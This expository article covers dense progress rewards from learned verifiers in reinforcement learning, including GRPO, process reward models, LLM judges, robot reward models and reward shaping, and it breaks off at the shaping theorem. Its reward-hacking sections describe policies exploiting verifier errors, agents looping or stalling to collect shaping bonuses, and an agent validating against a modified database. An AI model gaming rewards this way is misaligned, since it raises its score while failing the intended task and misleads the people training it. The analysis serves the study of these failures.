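# Dense progress rewards from learned verifiers in reinforcement learning: sample efficiency and reward hacking

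## Why success-only rewards teach slowly, and what a learned verifier adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have long used it for games and robot control, and now also use it to improve the reasoning of language models. In many of these uses, the reward arrives only at the end of an attempt and depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Such a success reward, also called a sparse reward, is easy to specify, but the learner may need a very large number of attempts before it improves.

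A learned verifier is a model trained to judge attempts at a task, or parts of attempts. It can give an unfinished attempt a progress score, which estimates how far the attempt has come or how likely it is to succeed. A training procedure can convert that score into additional reward. This can speed up learning, but it also adds a new way for training to fail, because verifiers make mistakes and some of those mistakes give attempts more reward than they deserve.

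### A robot task and a mathematics problem

Two tasks illustrate the vocabulary. The first, from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), is set in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. A robot arm has to pick up a bottle of ketchup and put it where an instruction directs. The second is a sample problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), taken from the paper's GSM8K dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The solution takes three lines: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6.

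At each step in both tasks, the learner is in some state (what the camera shows, or the problem plus the text so far) and takes an action (a movement, or the next piece of text). The policy is the rule that picks the action, in practice a neural network. One run from start to finish is an attempt, also called an episode, trajectory or rollout. The return at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away counts for about 0.13.

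If the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, the average return from a state is the chance of succeeding from there. An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state, so here it is the change in the chance of success. Suppose a model that has written "8 dozen" goes on to the right answer 60% of the time. If its next line is 8 × 12 = 96, the chance rises to 90%, and that line has an advantage of +0.3. If it writes 86 instead, the chance might drop to 5%, for an advantage of −0.55. Training would be quick if the learner knew the advantage of every step, but it receives only a 0 or a 1 at the end.

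### Which step caused the result

The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame for an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky in 1961. The problem is hard partly because the decisive action may come long before the outcome, and partly because an attempt can succeed by luck despite a bad action.

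Longer attempts make both worse. Beth's cookies need only a few lines. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) on competition problems from AIME 2025. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then dozens of sensible ones, a method that scores only whole attempts penalises them all equally.

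Learning from success alone still works given enough attempts, because good steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, and the effects of irrelevant steps average out. But in longer attempts, more irrelevant steps are rewarded with each success, so it takes more attempts to average out their effects.

A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize reasoning errors that leave the answer unchanged. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to check the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter model. After training that used only final answers, 12.4% of its solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. When a learned verifier's scores replaced the final-answer check in training, with the same selection among candidate solutions at test time, the figure was 5.5%.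 These estimates are noisy, and the first could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether both raters or only one had to flag the error, but the difference is in the expected direction.

### Learning from stored attempts and from fresh ones

How much a lack of signal slows learning depends on whether the algorithm can reuse old attempts. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's attempts, so they need new ones for nearly every update. Off-policy methods also learn from stored attempts, including those of much older policies. This reuse matters a great deal on a physical robot, where every attempt takes real time.

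Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe, is off-policy. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After each movement the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer. For each update it draws a random batch from the buffer and moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

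target = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′ | s′)]

Here r is the stored reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and a′ an action that the current policy picks there. The term with α is a bonus for unpredictability, which keeps the arm trying different movements. The actor then shifts towards actions to which the critic gives high values, with the same bonus. (In practice SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because single estimates tend to run too high.)

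With a success reward, r is 0 in every record except the last one of a successful attempt. Until the buffer holds a success, the targets contain no information about the task. Once it does, the critic raises its value for the final movement, then for the one before it, and so on back through the attempt over many updates. If earlier steps are also rewarded, the information has fewer steps to pass back through.

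Engineers can write such a reward by hand, but it takes work. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time by rewarding its forward speed at each time step. They needed a motion-capture system to measure the speed, and they had to add penalties for the robot's most common failures, which were tilting and stretching its front legs under its body. In a task where a robotic hand turned a valve, they attached a motor to the valve to read its true position. No comparable sensor exists for progress on a mathematics problem.

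Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, is on-policy in outline and has no critic, since a critic is typically about as large as the policy itself. For each problem the policy writes a group of attempts, 64 in the original experiments. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

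When the reward comes only at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how far the policy may move. If one attempt in 16 is right, each of its tokens gets +3.87 and each token in the other 15 gets −0.26. The −0.26 also applies to correct steps in the failed attempts, such as "8 × 12 = 96" in a solution that fails on its last line.

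Dropping the critic makes credit assignment worse. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, restores the critic for long reasoning and scores 60.4 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. That is more than 10 points above DAPO, a GRPO variant without a critic, trained from the same starting model. VAPO combines several changes, so the critic alone may not explain the gap. A critic also learns from the same rewards as the policy, so if no attempt succeeds, neither has anything to learn from.

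### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO has a more serious problem than diluted credit. If all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If a policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G independent attempts has this outcome with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

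If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The policy learns nothing from those groups, even though the model has generated 16 full solutions for each. With 64 attempts, the chance is still 27%, and each group takes four times as much compute. If the model solves the problem only once in 500 tries, every attempt fails in about 97% of groups of 16.

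Real problem sets contain many such cases. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using another team's records of Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They estimate that 44% of groups would be silent with 8 attempts per group, and 32% with 16. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts instead gives 43% and 30%. These figures include easy problems on which every attempt succeeds. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted silent groups in an actual training run on GSM8K with four attempts per group. Of 800 groups, 69% were silent, with 55% all wrong and 14.5% all right.

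The same experiments show how much this hurts. With groups of four, 200 training steps took a 9-billion-parameter model from 25.5% to only 28.4% on the test problems. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems whatever the cause.

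A learned verifier is one of several remedies. Larger groups also help but require more sampling. DAPO discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and samples again, which avoids empty updates but cannot produce a success on a problem the model never solves. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a right attempt always counts +1 and a wrong one −1, and reach 73.8% with groups of four. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) starts the model partway through a correct solution and withdraws this help later in training. With equal training compute, this roughly doubled the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on hard held-out problems, but it requires a reference solution for each training problem.

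So silent groups alone do not justify a verifier, but a verifier can also rank failures. The fixed reference pushes down all 16 wrong attempts equally, including one that went wrong only in the last line. A verifier can give that attempt 0.7 and a hopeless one 0.1, so GRPO has something to compare. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes small differences count as much as large ones, so if the scores differ only by the verifier's noise, the policy trains on that noise.

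### Exact checkers and learned verifiers

The success reward usually comes from an exact checker, a program that tests the result by a fixed rule, such as comparing a final math answer with a stored correct one or running tests on code. An exact checker is consistent and takes little compute, but it needs a finished attempt and something to check it against. It cannot rate the step "8 × 12 = 96" in the cookie problem by string comparison, because that step is not a final answer.

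Learned verifiers differ in what they score and how their training data is labeled. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome reward model (ORM) as a trained verifier that scores an attempt after its last step, and a process reward model (PRM) as one that scores each step. For an ORM, an exact checker can label any number of sampled solutions as right or wrong. For the PRM of Uesato and colleagues, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, so that every step before it counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. This took a lot of work and yielded only 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Later methods estimate step labels automatically or prompt a general model for a score without further training.

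The approach developed in mathematics between 2021 and 2023. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and Uesato and colleagues compared outcome labels with step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained process reward models (PRMs) on step labels from human raters, a method that Setlur and colleagues consider too expensive to scale.

A dense reward carries information at many steps, and a process reward model (PRM) is a natural source of one. Some papers also call a graded score for a whole attempt dense, because it carries more information than a 0 or a 1. Such a score can break the tie when every attempt in a group would otherwise get the same reward, but every token in an attempt still receives the same score.

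### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward used in training while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a true reward, which is the best available measure of the intended task and is kept separate from the training reward. Exact checkers can also be hacked, as the flawed solutions with right answers show, but a learned verifier can be hacked in more ways.

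Cobbe and colleagues saw an early sign of reward hacking without any reinforcement learning. Their 6-billion-parameter model generated many solutions per problem, and their verifier picked the one it scored highest. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which a wide enough search eventually finds. Training against a verifier is also a search, and it is more persistent because each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

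A verifier that scores only finished attempts can make one mistake per attempt, but scoring every step gives it many more chances. If it scores 200 intermediate states and overrates each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one undeserved reward is about 87%, assuming independent errors (real ones probably cluster). Unfinished work is also harder to judge. The gripper may block the view of the ketchup bottle so that it looks firmly held. Dense rewards help with credit assignment because they arrive right after the action, so an undeserved reward also reinforces the specific action that triggered it.

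The verifier can also become less accurate during training, because the policy starts to produce attempts unlike those the verifier was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* therefore includes a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest attempts, mixed with 10% of older data.

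## Getting a progress score from a verifier and testing it

Developers can get a progress score by having people mark the steps of an attempt, or by having a program finish each partial attempt several times and count the successes. They can also train a model on robot video, or prompt a general model with no further training. These methods differ in how much labor and computing they need and in what the score measures. A step can be correct without bringing the answer closer, and a robot can be near success after a clumsy movement, so two scores may disagree without either being wrong.

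### Step labels from people

PRM800K is a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a version of GPT-4 to write each step on its own line, sampled its solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset than GSM8K, and asked people to label each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct and reasonable, a positive step also moves the solution forward, and anything else is negative. In the main phase, labelers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

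To be admitted, labelers had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers later mixed more test questions in with the real ones and used them to identify labelers whose quality had slipped. The labelers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after filtering.

The team also prioritized labeling solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model (PRM), because each contained a mistake that the PRM had missed. They estimate that a label on one of these solutions was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. This estimate comes from a simulation that used a large PRM in place of human labelers, because a comparison using people would have cost too much.

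The trained PRM predicts a label after each step, and a solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. The version that worked best counted neutral steps as good, so a correct step that makes no progress is not penalized. This suits the original purpose of picking the best of many finished solutions, but it is an odd way to score progress because the product can only fall as a solution grows. It reflects the errors so far but not how much work remains.

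### Step labels from finishing the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with a second language model, the completer. The completer takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. The step's label is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on repeated random sampling. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

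In the cookie problem, suppose five of eight completions succeed after "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". The soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. After the false step "8 × 12 = 86", one of eight completions might still correct the error and reach the right answer. The soft label is then 0.125, but the hard label is still 1.

This explains why hard labels, which were 86% accurate with four completions on 160 steps the team labelled by hand, became less accurate with more. If the completer recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, that step will be labelled good 34% of the time with four completions and 57% of the time with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew. The team still trained on hard labels, using eight completions per step, because hard labels fit a standard language-model pipeline and the resulting verifiers performed about as well as those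 trained on soft labels.

A weak completer causes the opposite error. If it can finish a hard problem only 5% of the time even from a correct step, all eight completions fail in 66% of cases and the correct step gets a 0. *SCAN* (2025) traces most of the noise in such labels to the completer's limits. Because the label depends on both the step and the completer, the completer can be chosen deliberately, as it is when progress is measured with a prover policy.

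The method needs no labelers, but it takes a lot of computation. Wang, Li and colleagues labeled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. If the MATH solutions had averaged five steps, labeling them would have taken almost 11 million completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation with a binary search for the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If no completion succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. For a 16-step solution with eight completions per point, this takes 32 completions instead of 128.

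Automatic labels can also outperform human ones if they fit the policy better. On MATH, a verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels picked better solutions than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues say this is probably because the PRM800K labels describe GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models in the test, and because the automatic dataset was four times as large.

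Other methods don't use completions. PRIME derives implicit step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. In *SPARE* (2025), a language model compares all the steps with a reference solution in a single pass. On 30 hand-labelled GSM8K examples, SPARE's labels were 87.5% accurate, compared with 87.3% for labels from completions, and SPARE used less compute.

Such averages can hide large differences between kinds of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a prompted model to label the steps of agents that search documents for answers. The research team agreed with 84% of the model's labels on 50 attempts. A separate audit with a frontier model measured agreement by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning made up only 10% of the steps in that audit, but it makes up nearly all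 of a mathematical solution.

Even a formal proof checker can lead to wrong labels. The pipeline in *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the proof language Lean and labels it correct if Lean accepts it. In one example, a mathematically sound step is labeled an error because its translation refers to a library lemma in a form that the installed version does not accept.

### Reward models trained on robot video

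Large robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because people recorded them as demonstrations for robots to copy. A verifier trained on them alone would have little reason to give a low score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, therefore turned successes into failures in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video becomes a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure for one to clean the pot.
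- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stops before it has finished.

Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), and a vision-language model filters out examples whose score does not fit. The team added real successes and failures with human progress ratings from another project, RoboArena, then fine-tuned the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 scored videos. Training without the artificial failures raised the 4-billion-parameter version's average error on the team's test set from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

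RoboReward gives one score per video, for the state at the end. To get a progress curve, a user has to score longer and longer clips of the same attempt. Its shortened training videos resemble these clips, but the model is designed to judge whole episodes.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) describes two other approaches. ReWiND plays parts of successful videos backwards to also give the model examples of falling progress. This takes little effort, but reversed video can show physically impossible events and may not look like a real mistake. Robometer also trains on comparisons between attempts, which lets it learn from failures that have no exact score. Its 4-billion-parameter version trained on about a million comparisons.

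The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took 11 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. This requires no annotation, but it counts a pause or a fumbled grasp as progress. The labels are also hard to predict from images. On held-out frames, the trained model chose the exact label 13.9% of the time, and its average error was 0.302. If the frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.273, although it could not rank any two frames. A progress query took about 0.36 seconds on one graphics card. Wu and colleagues queried the model every ten environment steps and kept the score fixed in between.

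### Prompting a general model

A general model can score an attempt with no training at all. The usual method, a language-model judge, asks it for a number from, say, 1 to 5. Before the model writes the number, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The judge reports only the most likely score and discards the other probabilities. Kwok and colleagues use them all:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

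Here x is the task and τ is the attempt, or the part of it completed so far. The innermost sum multiplies the numerical value φ(v_g) of each of the G possible score tokens by the token's probability and adds the results, which gives the expected score. The outer sums and the division average this score over C criteria and K separate evaluations. A final rescaling puts the result between 0 and 1.

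As a small example, take one criterion, one evaluation and a five-point scale. The probabilities are invented.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Judge reports | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.50 |
| Attempt B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.25 |

For attempt A the expected score is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.60 = 4.50, and for B it is 4.25, although the judge gives both attempts a 5. After rescaling, A has 0.875 and B has 0.8125. A second criterion might give A 4.1 and B 4.3. The averages would then be 4.30 and 4.275, reducing A's lead to 0.025.

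Kwok and colleagues test this on a pair of attempts at query-optimize, a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An agent has to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other gave up on the original query, ran it on a modified copy of the database instead, and compared against that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verifier, noticed the flaw but described it in mild terms. The researchers scored the pair 100 times:

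| Method | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected score removes the ties but introduces errors. Whenever the judge ranked one attempt above another, it was right. If a coin flip broke its ties, it would be right about 56 times in 100, so the expected score does carry extra information. In training, though, a wrong order is worse than a tie, because it gives the worse attempt the higher reward, while a tie only leaves the policy without a signal about which attempt is better.

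Repeating the evaluation improves accuracy only slightly. On Terminal-Bench as a whole, the expected score ordered pairs correctly 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. Sixteen independent votes, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority in about 97% of cases. Most of the errors must therefore recur each time the model evaluates the same pair, so averaging cannot remove them. Combining separate criteria also helps a little. Scores from three narrower questions (whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output is right and whether the logs show errors) each ordered between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs correctly, and their average ordered 78.3% correctly.

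The method needs no training data, but every score requires model calls. The main experiments used three criteria and eight repetitions, or 24 evaluations per comparison, so a progress curve with ten points would take 240 evaluations. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and then read the score probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. With one evaluation, this approach ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for the whole-number scores from GPT-5.5.

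A finer scale may matter less in training than in these comparisons. When Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with one learned score per episode, five-level scores worked about as well as continuous ones.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows a vision-language model the video so far, states that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether this is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the token "True". This takes one pass through the model per point on the progress curve and requires no numerical rating. However, the score measures the model's confidence that the task is finished, which doesn't necessarily rise evenly as the robot makes progress, because the statement is still false when the robot is halfway through.

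To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores within each episode so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaling needs the whole episode, so it can't be done while the robot is still moving. It also means that even a failed attempt scores 1 at some point. They use the rescaled curve for plots and for measuring order, and the raw scores to compare attempts.

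### Three offline tests

Developers usually test a score on recorded attempts before training with it. Pairwise preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better attempt gets the higher score. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the score and a human rating. Value-order correlation measures how closely the ranking of scores at successive points in one attempt matches their order in time. It is 1 if the score rises at every point, around 0 if score and time are unrelated, and −1 if the score always falls. If five successive scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third are out of order, and the correlation is 0.9.

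Kwok and colleagues compared four robot scorers on RoboRewardBench, Lee and colleagues' human-checked test set. They measured preference accuracy on 500 pairs of videos and value-order correlation on 500 attempts. The last column comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran two of the scorers on 497 successful episodes from their own benchmark, ManiRewardBench.

| Scorer | Preference accuracy | Value-order correlation, RoboRewardBench | Value-order correlation, ManiRewardBench |
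|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 87.4% | 0.966 | – |
| RoboReward-8B | 81.4% | 0.877 | – |
| Robometer-4B | 78.8% | 0.780 | 0.858 |
| TOPReward | 74.7% | 0.565 | 0.942 |

Each team's method ranks first in its own test, and the order of Robometer and TOPReward reverses between tests. Differences in set-up probably explain part of this. Chen and colleagues found that TOPReward is sensitive to the underlying model, with a correlation of 0.942 on one 8-billion-parameter model and 0.619 on another, and that wrapping the prompt in a chat format can make it much worse. Kwok and colleagues ran TOPReward on a newer model and report that the model's probability of "True" reached 1.0 almost immediately, which left no differences in score to rank.

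The reported errors for RoboReward-8B also disagree. Kwok and colleagues measured an average error of 1.11 points on the five-point scale, which fell to 0.72 when they used expected scores and eight repetitions. Lee and colleagues, who built the model, report 0.665 without either change. The two teams may have used different samples or averaged differently. But 1.11 is a poor result for a trained model, since always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the ratings were evenly spread. The improvement to 0.72 may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

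### What value-order correlation proves

On a smooth demonstration, elapsed time is a fair substitute for progress, so a low value-order correlation there is a bad sign, but a high one shows only that the score tends to rise. A stopwatch uses no camera images or instruction, yet it would get a perfect correlation because its reading rises at every step.

RoboRewardBench makes this worse because it deliberately pairs some videos with the wrong instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot makes no progress towards cleaning the pot, however long it works. If the 500 attempts include such videos, a correlation of 0.966 is too high for a good progress score.

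The problem is clearer on Terminal-Bench, where the correlation was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones, so the score rose with time almost as consistently in failed runs as in successful ones. Some of that rise may reflect real progress, since an agent can do useful work before failing at its last command. The correlation also ignores the size of the rise. A steady rise from 0.10 to 0.15 gives the same correlation as one from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the one failed run that Kwok and colleagues plot, the score does stay low. They conclude that the score is a "calibrated estimator of task progress", but calibration concerns the values of the scores, and this test uses only their order.

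Chen and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and test whether the score depends on the instruction. On 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with one from another task, so the score reflects more than elapsed time. They also scored 20 videos against 20 instructions and measured the share of the total weight on the correct matches. TOPReward reached 0.42 and Robometer 0.15, compared with 0.05 by chance, although Robometer had a high value-order correlation on the same team's data.

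TOPReward also tests how well two methods distinguish 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones, measured by the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure (0.5 for guessing). Generative Value Learning, an earlier method that asks a model to rate shuffled video frames, reached 0.73 when each attempt's value-order correlation was used as its success score. A success score built from TOPReward's token probabilities reached 0.94 on the same underlying model. The use of correlation does not fully explain the gap, because the earlier method's ratings were already poor on that model.

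### Tests that include mistakes and recovery

In October 2026 Wang, Niu and colleagues released ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot episodes in which people marked the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The robot either turns parcels so that their labels show, or picks up medicine bottles, scans them and puts them away.

The annotations define a progress target that rises steadily within a stage but falls during a mistake. It falls as fast as it was rising before, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. After the mistake, it rises at the speed needed to reach the stage's final value on time. Suppose the target is at 0.40 and rising by 0.01 per frame when the robot drops a bottle, and the mistake lasts 20 frames. The target falls to 0.20. If the stage should end at 0.50 and 30 frames remain, the target then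 rises by 0.01 per frame again.

Wang, Niu and colleagues rank scores against the target instead of against time, and this changes which scores look good. Suppose the target at five successive points is 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60. Value-order correlation, which compares a score's ranking with time order, gives only 0.6 to a score that matches the target exactly and 1.0 to a stopwatch. Ranking against the target gives the exact match 1.0 and the stopwatch 0.6. They also measure average error and how much the score jumps between neighbouring frames. Jumps matter if training rewards changes in the score, because the noise then becomes part of the reward.

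One of their comparisons shows why the test episodes need to contain mistakes. They took one trained model, which outputs a probability for each level of progress, and converted its output into a single number either by taking the median or by picking the likely level closest to the previous estimate. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test episodes contained a mistake, the two methods had almost the same average error, about 0.011. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 did, the median's error was 0.060 and the other method's was 0.033.

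Expected scores can have the same problem. If a model splits most of its probability between "nearly done" and "just dropped it", the average falls between them, at a level that has low probability.

ReSTEP covers only two tasks on one type of robot, and the rate at which its target falls was set by convention rather than measured. Every episode also ends in success, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a score keeps rising in an attempt that never recovers, as happened on Terminal-Bench. A fuller test would add failed attempts and wrong instructions. Even that would not replace an audit for exploitable errors, which has to look for attempts that receive more reward than their progress justifies.

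### Whether offline results predict training results

Lee and colleagues took versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and used each to train simulated robots. Robots trained with more accurate versions tended to have higher final success, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. This supports testing a reward model by measuring its error against known ratings, at least when comparing versions of the same model.

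The link between offline scores and policy success is less clear across different reward models. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting policy with four reward models on simulated tasks. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 57.4% with Robometer, but fell to 53.4% with RoboReward and 51.1% with TOPReward. RoboReward did worse than Robometer here even though its value-order correlation on RoboRewardBench was much higher. This may be because it was used to score moments within an episode, which its developers did not intend. Wu and colleagues' own model gave the best result, 58.9%, despite its large offline error against the clock labels. They trained only one policy per reward model, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

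## Turning progress scores into rewards without changing the goal

There are two ways to turn a progress score into a step reward. The first uses the score itself, so a robot receives 0.75 for every step it spends in a state with a score of 0.75. The second uses the change in the score, so the robot receives a positive reward when the score rises and a negative one when it falls. Both reward progress on a smooth, successful attempt, but they can lead to opposite behaviour when the robot can choose to wait.

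### Paying the score and paying the change

Suppose a robot gets a success reward of 1 for putting the ketchup bottle in its place, and a verifier scores its progress after every step, starting from 0. In run A, the scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the attempt ends in success at step 4. In run B, the robot also reaches 0.75 at step 3, but then holds the bottle over the target until the attempt ends at step 10. For now, rewards are not discounted.

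If the reward at each step is the progress score, run A receives 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1, plus 1 for success, for a total of 3.5. Run B receives 0.25 + 0.5 and then 0.75 eight times, for a total of 6.75. The reward for waiting is almost twice the reward for finishing, even though the verifier's scores are all correct.

A smaller weight on the score reduces the problem, but how small it must be depends on how long an attempt can last. With a weight of λ, run A earns 1 + 2.5λ and run B earns 6.75λ, so finishing earns more only if λ is below about 0.24. If the robot could wait until step 200, λ would have to be below about 0.007.

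Kwok and colleagues use this conversion, adding λ times the score to the robot's reward at every step. Their robot still ended with a higher success rate than one trained on the success reward alone. Adding the score therefore does not always lead to waiting, but nothing in the formula prevents it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses in general can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

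If the reward at each step is the change in progress score, run A earns 0.25 four times, plus 1 for success, for a total of 2. Run B earns 0.75 as its score rises and nothing while it waits. Finishing now earns more than waiting, but run B still keeps 0.75 without completing the task, which matters if the last movement is risky. Suppose that releasing the bottle succeeds with probability p and otherwise knocks it off the table, which returns the score to 0. A robot that tries earns 2p on average, and one that waits earns 0.75. Waiting therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.375, although the success reward alone would favour trying at any p above zero.

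The correction is to count the score at the end of every attempt as 0, whatever the verifier's output. The last change in each run is then 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the totals match those from the success reward alone:

| Reward used in training | Run A (succeeds) | Run B (waits) |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 1 | 0 |
| Plus the score at every step | 3.5 | 6.75 |
| Plus the change in score | 2 | 0.75 |
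| Plus the change, with a final score of 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the correction, run A receives 0.25 at each of its four steps, because the success reward of 1 and the −0.75 at the end add up to 0.25. The progress rewards give the robot part of the success reward early, and the correction subtracts them if it fails.

### Riding in circles

Rewarding increases in the progress score without penalizing decreases causes a different failure. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under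 reward transformations*. It received a reward on the half of each circle that took it closer to the goal and no penalty on the other half.

Modern algorithms fail in the same way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with one opening. In 20 runs, they gave a bonus for each step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and almost all their final attempts went in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and yields about 2.0 in discounted reward if repeated forever, which is about as much as reaching the goal. When they used the same distance but also penalized moving away, 17 of 20 agents learned.

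### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Their shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

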